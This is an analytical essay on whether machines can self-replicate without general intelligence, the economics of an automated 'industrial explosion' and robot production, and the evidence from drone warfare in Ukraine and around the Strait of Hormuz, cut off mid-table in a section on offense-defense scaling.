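Von Neumann's theoretical self-copying machine needed no intelligence, but he assumed it had an unlimited supply of finished parts. A real machine would have to make its parts from raw materials or get them from people. Engineers have built machines that assemble copies of themselves, but people have always supplied essential parts. The only man-made system that builds more of itself from raw materials is a whole industrial economy, and it depends on human workers. How far machines can reproduce without general intelligence therefore depends on how much of those workers' labour narrow software can take over.

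### What closure requires

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy, information and labour that a replicating system supplies for itself. A system with 100 percent closure has to do all of the following:

- It makes every part it contains, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- It extracts every material in those parts from its surroundings.
- It builds a power supply for each copy.
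- It holds the instructions for making a copy and uses them to control the work.
- It does the labour that people do in an ordinary factory, such as clearing a jammed machine.

In a paper based on a NASA summer study, Freitas and Zachary (1981) pointed out that a factory able to make every kind of part may still be unable to make enough of them or make them fast enough.

A machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own, which may require further machines. Suppose a factory starts with a list of 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines needed to make them add, on average, one new kind for every two on the list. If the same ratio holds for each set of additions, the list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and levels off at 2,000. If each kind added an average of one or more new kinds, the list would grow forever and the factory could never achieve closure.

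Human industry as a whole can reproduce itself, since factories made the machines that factories now use. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives a smaller, partial example: Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. People ran the complex, and it did not build a copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

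Materials become much harder to supply as closure approaches 100 percent. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) calculated how much lunar soil a factory on the Moon would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For 100 percent closure, a design that used only 18 chemical elements needed 45 kilograms. A design that used 84 elements, based on American industry's consumption, needed 2,984 kilograms, because some elements are very scarce in lunar soil. Either design could reach 90 percent closure with 14 kilograms or less. The study concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper than making it.

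Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts" because a system needs them only in small amounts but cannot do without them. Microchips are usually the first example. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. A small replicator that made its own chips would therefore have to copy tonnes of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips.

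### The effect of a gap

Suppose a 100-tonne machine builds one copy of itself a year and has 96 percent closure, so each copy needs four tonnes of parts from outside. If suppliers can deliver only 400 tonnes of these parts a year, the machines can build at most 100 copies a year, however many machines there are.

For the first seven years this limit makes no difference, and one machine becomes 128. After that, the population grows by 100 a year instead of doubling, reaching 1,428 by year 20. Full closure would have produced more than a million machines by then. Growth would stop if the deliveries stopped.

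Better closure only postpones the limit. At 99.9 percent, each copy needs a tenth of a tonne of parts from outside, so the same supply allows 4,000 copies a year. This is 40 times as many, but a population that doubles every year reaches the new limit only about five years later. To keep growing exponentially, the machines need either full closure or a supply of outside parts that grows as fast as their population.

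Partial closure is still valuable to a manufacturer. Freitas and Merkle give the gain as

output ÷ outside supply = 1 ÷ (1 − C),

where C is closure as a fraction. At 96 percent closure, every tonne of outside parts yields 25 tonnes of machines.

A manufacturer can therefore get most of the economic benefit of replication and still withhold one input for safety, as the broadcast architecture does by keeping the instructions outside the machines. In guidelines completed in 2000, the Foresight Institute recommended that replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. This protects well against accidents, but it offers no protection against an owner who controls the supply and wants the machines to multiply.

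### What engineers have designed and built

The NASA team, which met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980, produced one of the most detailed designs. Its "seed" factory would weigh about 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. Robots would strip-mine the soil and use focused sunlight to melt some of it into a basalt floor. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other sections would turn them into parts and assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would cover the factory.

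Freitas and Zachary assumed that the seed would take a year to produce its own mass. They calculated that if the machines cooperated on each copy, output could pass four billion tonnes a year after 18 years, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. But the one-year figure was a trial value, and they described their numbers as crude estimates.

They estimated that the factory's computers would need about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) to run it and 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) to describe it. That now fits on a cheap memory stick, so storage is no longer an obstacle, but the computer would also have to deploy, run and repair a complicated factory without help. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that an artificial replicator can control everything needed to copy itself. But a virus copies a file on a computer that already works, while a factory has to cope with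 worn drills and unexpected rock. Freitas and Zachary allowed for people on Earth to control the lunar machines remotely, in which case the factory would copy its own hardware while people made the decisions.

The machines that engineers have built copy much less of themselves. RepRap, a 3D-printer project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, prints many of the plastic parts for another printer. People supply the motors, electronics and metal rods, and put the new printer together. In the same year, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a small tower of motorised cubes that could build a second tower from cubes that people had made and placed within its reach.

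Amira Abdel-Rahman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed robots that resemble large inchworms and join magnetic parts together. A computer program calculates how many robots a job needs, then assigns each one to work on the structure, a copy of itself or a larger robot. The process doesn't need a human controller or general intelligence, but people still have to make the parts in advance. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, Lipson said that this dependence rules out runaway replication, though future robots might overcome it.

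Living cells avoid some of the difficulty of manufacturing parts. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues describe xenobots, tiny robots made by shaping frog cells into forms chosen with the help of computer simulations. In 2021, Kriegman and others reported that xenobots could reproduce by gathering loose stem cells in a dish into new xenobots, which *Mind the matter* describes as similar to the originals in form and abilities. But each stem cell is already a complicated finished part, and the xenobots have to find a supply of them.

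*Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes robots made of modules called Truss Links. These robots can grow by adding links from their surroundings or from other machines. In one experiment, a tetrahedral robot helped a flat arrangement of links form a tetrahedron too. In every physical experiment, a person at a keyboard controlled the links or triggered preset movements. The robots also need "a continued supply of robot material", which in practice means manufactured links.

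Lipson, now at Columbia University, was also involved in the most recent demonstration. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports preliminary tests of robots made of three or five identical modules. A parent robot docks with spare modules one by one until they form a second robot, which then separates, leaving the parent with all its own modules. As with the Cornell cubes of 2005, people supply every module, but here a human operator also steers the parent throughout.

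Simulations of self-replication can leave out the hardest steps. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) designed six kinds of simple machine that together sort blocks, copy instructions and build more machines. Each machine performs one task, so the scheme requires very little intelligence. But Lano assumes an essentially unlimited supply of ready-made blocks, some of which already contain the moving parts, and a world with no gravity in which joints never break.

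The physical experiments show that a machine can assemble a copy of itself without general intelligence, but making the parts remains an unsolved problem. One approach is to simplify the replicator until narrow software can run all of it. The space engineer Alex Ellery has proposed a design with a short list of materials, a single electrochemical process for extracting metals, and 3D-printed electric motors. Printed vacuum tubes would replace microchips, so the machine would not need a chip factory. But if each tube stored one bit, storing the 16 billion bits in the NASA design would take 16 billion tubes, so the replicator would need either a much simpler controller or another kind of memory.

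The alternative is to keep industry as complicated as it is and build machines that can do every job people do in it. That would require something close to general intelligence.

Bacteria show that the simple approach can work with molecular machinery, so a large replicator without general intelligence is possible in principle. Nobody has shown that the approach can work with metal and motors, and no experiment so far has come close to full closure. The NASA team warned that each machine added to fill a gap may create new gaps.

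### The whole economy as the replicator

An economy can produce everything it needs except labour, because factories cannot make workers. If robots could replace all the workers, there would be an industrial explosion. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson described a similar idea, an "egg" machine that would grow into an industrial complex. It would give rich and poor nations very fast growth or, if people used it unwisely, "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

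Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note:

- AI directs human workers, for example by watching their work through wearable cameras and advising them as they go. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce.
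- Robots replace the workers. No single robot copies itself, but the factories together produce everything needed for more factories. The number of robots might at first double in about a year.
- Extremely small machines take over production and build with atomic precision. Doubling times might fall to days or weeks, as in small animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

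They estimate the one-year doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturing in 2022 produced output worth about half its physical capital, so it would take about two years to reproduce that capital. They expect good management by AI to shorten this to a year or less. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen this to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour would shorten it to about one.

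At the end of their appendix, however, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doublings would take "a few years". The difference matters because they expect growth to accelerate. Robots become cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience, and they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots. The number would then grow 512-fold in a little over five years if the first doubling took one year, and in almost 16 years if it took three.

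Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses, and how much aluminium an aircraft factory uses. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

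Binder turned this into a growth rate using another of von Neumann's ideas, a mathematical model of an expanding economy. In this model, the economy produces all its own inputs, including its workforce, so its growth depends on how it divides its resources between activities.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 identical machines, each machine can either mine four tonnes of metal a year or build two new machines a year, using two tonnes of metal for each. The economy grows fastest when the machines are split evenly. The 50 miners then produce 200 tonnes, exactly what the 50 builders need to make 100 new machines, so the number of machines doubles in a year. If 75 machines build, the other 25 mine only enough metal for 50 new machines. If 75 mine, the other 25 can build only 50 new machines, and some of the metal goes unused.

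Von Neumann's model extends this to any number of goods and activities. Let x be a list of how much of each activity the economy carries out. Table A lists what each activity needs at the start of the year, including equipment, and table B lists what it leaves at the end. The maximum growth factor is the largest number α for which some x satisfies

B·x ≥ α·A·x.

This means the economy ends the year with at least α times as much of every good as its activities needed at the start. In the 100-machine economy, α is 2.

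Binder found that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The result hardly changes if robots and computer chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of total output. Switching from fossil fuels to solar and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. The calculation assumes no new technology.

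An automated economy could grow this fast because it could reinvest nearly everything it made. Today, people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would help little without more workers to run them. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output and its owners consumed the rest.

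Growth would be slower at first, because few robots and automated factories exist yet. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Binder's result is good evidence that materials, energy and machinery would not limit a fully automated economy to today's growth rates. It doesn't show that narrow robots could automate the economy, because Binder assumes general AI and argues that it could also control robots. Davidson and Hadshar likewise assume plentiful AI labour that can operate machines as well as people use their bodies, so neither calculation applies to robots without these abilities.

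### When people still do one task in 20

Binder also considers robots that can do all but one in 20 tasks. If people all moved to the remaining task, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The closure formula gives the same answer with labour in place of parts, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) is 20. An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit in a little over four years.

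Growth would then stop more completely than it did for the 100-tonne machines. Those machines needed outside parts only to build new copies, but an economy needs people every day to do the tasks that robots can't. Output would stay at 20 times its original level until the workforce grew or robots could do more tasks. Binder expects people and AI to have automated the last tasks by then. This is reasonable if general AI can do the research, but with narrow robots, people would have to solve most of the remaining problems themselves.

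Output could double before labour became scarce if robots could do half of all tasks, and could grow fivefold if they could do 80 percent. Today's robots still handle unfamiliar objects poorly, and people must still do much more than one task in 20.

The 20-fold figure also assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. With narrow robots, that work would probably include finding faults, making repairs and handling unfamiliar objects, and someone trained as an accountant may not be good at it. If only a tenth of workers could learn these jobs, output could double rather than rise 20-fold.

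Narrow robots could therefore cause one very large increase in output, but not unlimited growth. They also could not run out of control as people fear replicators would, because the economy would stop if people stopped doing their share of the work. Robots have long helped to make other robots while people did the rest. Freitas and Zachary reported that in 1980 the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc announced a plant where robots would build other robots with only 100 human supervisors. Such a plant needs very few workers, but it still relies on outside suppliers for materials and components.

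### How fast people can build robots

Binder describes what an automated economy could do once it existed. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examined how quickly people could build the robots in the first place. Their report for the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that human engineers and workers run the factories, and mostly leaves out robots that build robots. They estimated production in 2025 and how fast it had been growing since 2022:

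| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Time for annual production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the trend for humanoid robots, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity rather than useful work. They think the figures for four-legged robots are more reliable, because companies already use them for inspection and security.

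Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how much faster production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War demand shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster in the United States, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing. From such cases, they conclude that a comparable shock could multiply the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones might then double every 10 to 16 months.

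A doubling time of a year is therefore not extraordinary for a single product. The warring countries achieved it by converting car factories and redirecting resources from the rest of the economy, but an entire economy has no outside resources to draw on. That is why Binder's result depends on robots replacing workers, and wartime production can neither confirm nor refute it.

Building new factories causes the first delay. China can build one in six to nine months with unlimited funding, while most Western countries need two years or more. An American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These numbers are small for a large industrial country, so time would be a greater problem than labour.

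The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40. In a basic humanoid, six of these are planetary reducers, an important type of which the world makes about three million a year. Even if robot makers bought all three million, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as were built in 2025. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

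Reducers limit humanoid production as the 400 tonnes of outside parts limited the 100-tonne machines, except that manufacturers can increase the supply of reducers. Reducers are much easier to make than microchips because they need accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they expect that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Drones are easier to make, and producing 300 to 500 million a year would be ambitious but physically possible.

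In Binder's model, robot production rises to tens of millions of units within a few years of general AI arriving. This is higher than Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids, but Binder also counts other robots, such as factory arms. A shortage of one kind of gear can also go unnoticed in tables that group all production into 402 industries. Such shortages could delay an industrial explosion by a few years, but they give little reason to think it could never happen, since factories can learn to make more gears.

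### Military power and citizens' leverage

A country that could double its output every year would soon be able to make more weapons than any rival that could not. Binder argues that population would then matter much less to military strength, because the country would need no workers to make weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. Two countries growing at the same rate could also have very different outputs if one started earlier. A two-year lead would mean four times the output if output doubles every year, or 2.3 times if it doubles every 20 months.

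In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They suggest that an authoritarian state might lose the race to general AI but still achieve industrial dominance. Greater output would not guarantee victory, because a rival with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack and might act before the gap became too wide.

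Narrow robots would give the leading country a temporary advantage. Suppose two countries of equal size double their output every year until a shortage of labour stops them at 20 times their original output. The country that starts two years earlier builds a lead of four to one, keeps it until it reaches the limit, and loses it within the next two years. A government that knows its advantage will soon disappear may be tempted to use it.

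Full automation would also weaken citizens' influence over their governments, which would no longer need them as soldiers or taxpayers. Binder compares the result to an oil state, whose rulers can already ignore their people.

Citizens could lose much of their leverage well before that. If a country had 20 million workers and robots that could do 19 in 20 of their tasks, it would need only one million people to keep output at its old level. If those people went on strike, the government could replace them from the other 19 million, provided the work was easy to learn. If the work took years to learn, the million would have enormous leverage and everyone else would have very little.

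Workers might not lose bargaining power steadily. Binder expects that factory employment might rise during the early investment boom, and Davidson and Hadshar's first stage also needs large numbers of manual workers, so their bargaining power could rise for a time. If output later approached 20 times its old level, the country would again need all 20 million workers, and a strike would again be hard to break. But a government that owned the machines, or could tax their owners, might decide that it was already rich enough and stop expanding output well before then.

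## Whether defences can keep pace with drones

A country that can make drones by the million gains little if its enemies can stop them cheaply. In Ukraine, where both sides have spent years working on this, defences stop most drones, but drones still cause most of the casualties because each side launches so many.

### Casualties in Ukraine

By Ukraine's count, drones now cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. The General Staff recorded 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of these casualties to drones (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). Oleksiy Melnyk, a former defence ministry official, put the share at 70 to 80 percent in May (Kyiv Independent, *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says*, 2026).

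Outsiders cannot verify these figures, and the share may be too high. Ukrainian units earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. Drone hits may also be easier to confirm than artillery hits, because drones film what they strike, while an artillery crew may never see where its shell landed. The ministry says a separate government body checks every video. An outside estimate from 2025 is slightly lower. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal on terrorism, quotes a finding by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged and destroyed.

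*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a much higher figure of 95 percent, given in September 2026 by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. But that figure is drones' share of strikes, and many strikes hit vehicles or buildings, or hit nobody.

The average drone causes few casualties, even though drones account for a large share of the total. Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. If it used them at the same rate in 2026, it used about 4.2 million in the ten months in which it counted 302,000 casualties from drones. That is one casualty for every 14 drones, and many of those casualties survived. Some of the drones were for reconnaissance or attacked equipment, so the rate for those aimed at soldiers must be higher. Even so, the rate used earlier to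 estimate the toll of a mass attack, one death for every eight drones, looks too high, at least against soldiers who expect drones.

### Jamming, cables and onboard guidance

Jamming has been the most important defence against small drones, and onboard guidance such as a target lock has weakened it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that 10 to 20 percent of strikes succeed without such guidance, and up to 70 or 80 percent with it. The drone flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres by itself, according to DroneXL (2026), which reported her research.

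Guidance lowers the cost of a successful attack. Choussat puts a basic attack drone at about $500 and a guidance module at another $500. At a success rate of 10 to 20 percent, each hit with unguided drones costs $2,500 to $5,000. Guided drones cost twice as much, but each hit costs only about $1,250 to $1,430, a saving of 43 to 75 percent. An army using guided drones also needs fewer pilots.

Both armies also get around jamming without AI, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it for up to 40 kilometres, according to Choussat. Forces News' *Are Ukrainian and Russian electronic jamming-resistant drones unstoppable?* reports that Russia uses thousands of these drones. Jamming has therefore become much less useful against small drones, even when people still do all the flying.

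Long-range drones have to pass through more layers of defence. Only about 10 percent of Ukraine's strike drones get through Russian air defences to their targets, according to *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, a summary of RUSI's research by the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi. An attack on a well-defended target often takes more than 100 drones just to exhaust the defences in one sector before the weapons meant to destroy the target arrive.

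Russia's defences also caught up with a better weapon, the GMLRS guided rocket that the United States and its allies supply to Ukraine, though it took about three years. The rockets did great damage at first, and nearly 70 percent hit their targets in 2022. The rate fell to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025. Ukraine's armed forces gave the researchers these figures and had no obvious reason to understate their success.

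### How much autonomy is confirmed

Guidance over the last few hundred metres is the best-documented form of autonomy in the war. Accounts of anything beyond it come mostly from the people who use or make the weapons:

- A Ukrainian officer said that small swarms attack in coordination under one pilot. "You set the target and they do the rest," he explained, in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
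- Ukraine's Saker Scout can reportedly recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing its radio and satellite signals.
- Russia's V2U carries an Nvidia processor and reportedly identifies targets without an operator.

The V2U shows how hard such claims are to settle. Vision of Humanity says it identifies targets without a human operator, while Choussat calls it semi-autonomous. Examiners can confirm that a captured drone has a powerful chip, but the chip doesn't reveal whether a person chose the target on a particular flight.

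Autonomy may also matter less to the outcome of the war than the attention it gets suggests. Noah Sylvia concluded in November 2026, in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, that AI and automation had contributed less to Ukraine's successes than the country's work to connect its systems and data. If so, most of the evidence on drones from Ukraine is about cheap, accurate weapons piloted by humans.

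### Ground robots

Ground robots have had a much smaller effect than aerial drones. In June 2025, Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian wheeled robot carrying 138 pounds (63 kilograms) of explosives, while drones filmed them holding up cardboard signs. The mission's commander was most pleased that he had lost no infantrymen. Fedorov has since called for an "Army of Robots".

One surrender does not show that robots can replace infantry. Andreas Urbanski, a guest contributor to RUSI who has worked in military hardware at Airbus, expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies. Russia's armed ground vehicle, the Uran-9, performed badly in Syria. According to Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields*, it struggled to spot enemies more than two kilometres away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. Ground robots have to cross mud, rubble and ditches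 that drones fly over, which is one reason the two have developed at such different speeds.

### Types of defence

Armies combine several defences, because each of them leaves something uncovered:

| Defence | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out or falsifies radio and navigation signals | Does nothing to a drone that needs no signal |
| Guns | Shoot drones down at close range | Each gun protects a small area |
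| Missiles | Destroy drones at longer range | High price and limited stocks |
| Interceptor drones | Fly at incoming drones and destroy them | Have to be fast enough to catch the target |
| Directed energy | Damages a drone's electronics with microwaves or a pulse | Buildings block much of the effect |
| Nets, bars and padding | Stop a drone before it reaches a person or vehicle | Protect only what they cover |

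Ukraine's first line of defence against long-range drones is deep belts of mobile teams with machine guns, anti-aircraft guns, shoulder-fired missiles and many thousands of interceptor drones, as described in RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026). These teams face several large attacks a week. Each attack usually begins with hundreds of attack drones and decoys, followed by tens of cruise missiles and a smaller number of ballistic missiles, so the drones can succeed by wearing out the defences even if none hits a target.

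Russia's defences are at least as thorough. RUSI judged them the most formidable in the world, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace. Russian vehicles carry netting, bar armour and short-range jammers, and shooting at drones is a central part of the infantry's limited training.

### The cost of stopping a drone

A defence that works may still be too expensive to continue. The cost-exchange ratio measures this by dividing what the defender spends to stop an attack by what the attacker spends to launch it. A ratio above one means the defender spends more.

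According to Choussat, the United States has spent millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design with five-figure prices, over the Strait of Hormuz. If he means the cost of each interception, the defender paid at least $2 million and the attacker less than $100,000, for a ratio above 20. For a Shahed that costs $50,000, the ratio is 40:

$2,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 40.

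At that rate, an attacker who spent $50 million on 1,000 drones would force the defender to spend $2 billion. A crew that fired two missiles at each drone, to be safe, would double the bill.

Interceptor drones can reverse this. Suppose that one costs $5,000, an assumed price, and that half of them hit. The defender then uses two interceptors on average for each drone stopped:

(2 × $5,000) ÷ $50,000 = 0.2.

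The defender now spends a fifth of what the attacker does. At the same hit rate, the defender would still spend less if interceptors cost more than assumed, up to $25,000 each. However, the calculation leaves out the radars, vehicles and crews, which the defender has to pay for even when there are no attacks.

Firing a missile can be worthwhile even if it costs 40 times as much as the drone. If a Shahed has an even chance of destroying equipment worth $10 million, letting it through costs $5 million on average, which is more than the $2 million missile. The ratio does show which side will run short first if the attacks continue. For a rich country, the limit may be how many missiles its factories can make rather than money.

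The hit rate can also fall sharply when the attacker switches to a different type of drone. Ukraine increased its use of interceptors in the spring of 2026, and in May they destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine began to shoot down fewer drones. These figures come from *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), Censor.NET's summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty. Texty's journalists blamed Ukraine's leaders for not anticipating jet-powered drones.

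Robert Tollast argues in RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* (November 2026) that quick improvements to a cheap design are valuable, but that their speed ultimately depends on engineering skills a country builds up over years. Engineers can fit a propeller-driven interceptor with a better camera in weeks, but they may need a new aircraft to catch a jet.

Kallenborn expected defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper than offensive ones because they do not need to move and can be designed for a familiar battlefield. This is reasonable for a gun beside a bridge but does not apply to an interceptor, which has to be faster than its target. An interceptor can still save money by carrying less fuel and a smaller warhead.

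### Russian air bases and the Strait of Hormuz

Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, is the most famous success of cheap drones against expensive targets. Ukraine used 117 drones and said it hit 41 aircraft. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* says that at least 13 aircraft were destroyed and cites Ukraine's estimate that they were worth $7 billion. That would be over $500 million for each of 13 aircraft, which is implausible for bombers designed in the Soviet era. The estimate makes more sense if it covers all 41, at about $170 million each, though some of those were presumably only damaged.

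Even if each drone cost $10,000 and the raid did only $500 million of damage, that damage was worth more than 400 times as much as the drones. But the raid worked mainly because the drones took off from trucks near the bases, bypassing the air defences between the two countries, and because the aircraft stood in the open. RUSI's researchers found that Ukraine has rarely been able to repeat operations that get around Russian defences in this way. A base commander can also build aircraft shelters, which cost far less than bombers.

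The 2026 fighting around the Strait of Hormuz tested active defence, because American forces knew drones were coming and shot at them. Choussat concludes that cheap drones let Iran "neuter" the conventional forces of a great power. His evidence on cost supports only the narrower claim that defending the strait was very expensive. It does not show how many drones got through or what they hit.

Conventional air power was also important in the same war. Vision of Humanity reports that American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of Operation Epic Fury, using software that helped to choose the targets. Iran's drones did not prevent these strikes, but they gave a weaker country a way to keep harming its opponents after it had lost control of its own skies. A government can find that useful even if it cannot win.

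### The dispute over whether drones changed war

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) made the leading sceptical case in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They described air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding. With modern sensors and missiles, a military can probably destroy any aircraft it detects, but a radar that searches for aircraft also reveals its own position. Success therefore depends on skilled people and many supporting systems, and drones have to hide just as other aircraft do. The researchers tested this argument on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and drew three conclusions.

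They thought drones were unlikely to favour the attacker because jamming and air defences can stop them. The small share of drones that reach their targets in Ukraine supports that premise. On the ground, the conclusion has also held up because drones themselves have made attacks harder. Anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front is in danger, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. The conclusion is weaker for strikes far behind the front. Marcel Plichta studied Ukraine's long-range drone attacks on military and industrial sites in Russia between June 2022 and January 2025, and found that they did severe harm even though air defences could shoot the drones down.

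Calcara and colleagues also doubted that drones would make weak countries equal to strong ones, because drones need expensive support and highly trained people. This argument has held up least well. Ukraine, with almost no navy, has destroyed about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, though missiles rather than drones sank some of the ships. In May 2025 one of its remotely piloted speedboats shot down two Russian fighter aircraft with missiles. But Ukraine has tens of millions of people, a large arms industry and Western fighter aircraft, and its drones depend on a national data system. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what a small or poor state could do.

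Their remaining conclusion was that drones would not replace close combat, because ground forces can conceal themselves. Infantry still take and hold ground in Ukraine. Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, goes too far when he calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot seize territory or protect a population. A weapon that stops the enemy's tanks affects who holds the territory. Concealment has also become harder behind the front. Russian drones have systematically attacked Ukrainian supply routes since early 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

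The later fighting is an imperfect test of the paper because the paper covered only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off. Large drones soon became less important in Ukraine. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), written by four of the paper's five authors, argued much the same. Small drones and one-way attack drones then did most of the damage. They have the same weaknesses as large drones, but their owners can tolerate losing them.

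Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, based his argument on that difference. Armies once had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. In 2024 he argued that cheap sensors, software and commercial parts had removed the need to choose, and he called the result "precise mass". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he says that the fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and between Israel and Iran definitively shows that the character of warfare has changed. Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, has also used the phrase "precise mass" about the war with Iran, according to WWSG, an agency that promotes him as a speaker.

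The two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. Calcara and colleagues ask whether a drone can survive modern defences, and it usually can't. Horowitz asks what an army can do if it no longer minds losing drones. If each drone costs $50,000 and 10 out of 100 arrive, the attacker pays $500,000 for each hit, which is a reasonable price for damaging an oil refinery despite the very low success rate.

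Neither argument implies that drones decide wars. Pettyjohn (2024) predicted in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* that drones would not determine the winner. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* points out that Ukraine was still slowly losing ground in 2025 despite being a world leader in using drones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russia has drones too and Ukraine might have lost far more without its own. But armies have kept their older weapons. According to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Russia will prioritise combining precise strikes with artillery because the new weapons cannot meet all its needs.

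"Revolution" is too strong a word if it means that older forces have become useless. But Horowitz now has the stronger case on the narrower question of who can strike accurately, how often and at what price.

### When more weapons help the defender

Most of this evidence concerns the current number of drones, and both sides could soon have many more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance can change when attacker and defender both increase their forces. In some kinds of conflict, these increases favour the attacker at first and then the defender.

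Their simplest example is a ground invasion. Suppose a front has ten points where an enemy could attack, and at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so he spreads his soldiers evenly. The attacker concentrates his, but loses two for every defender he meets. Their formula then gives these results when the two armies are equal in size:

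| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

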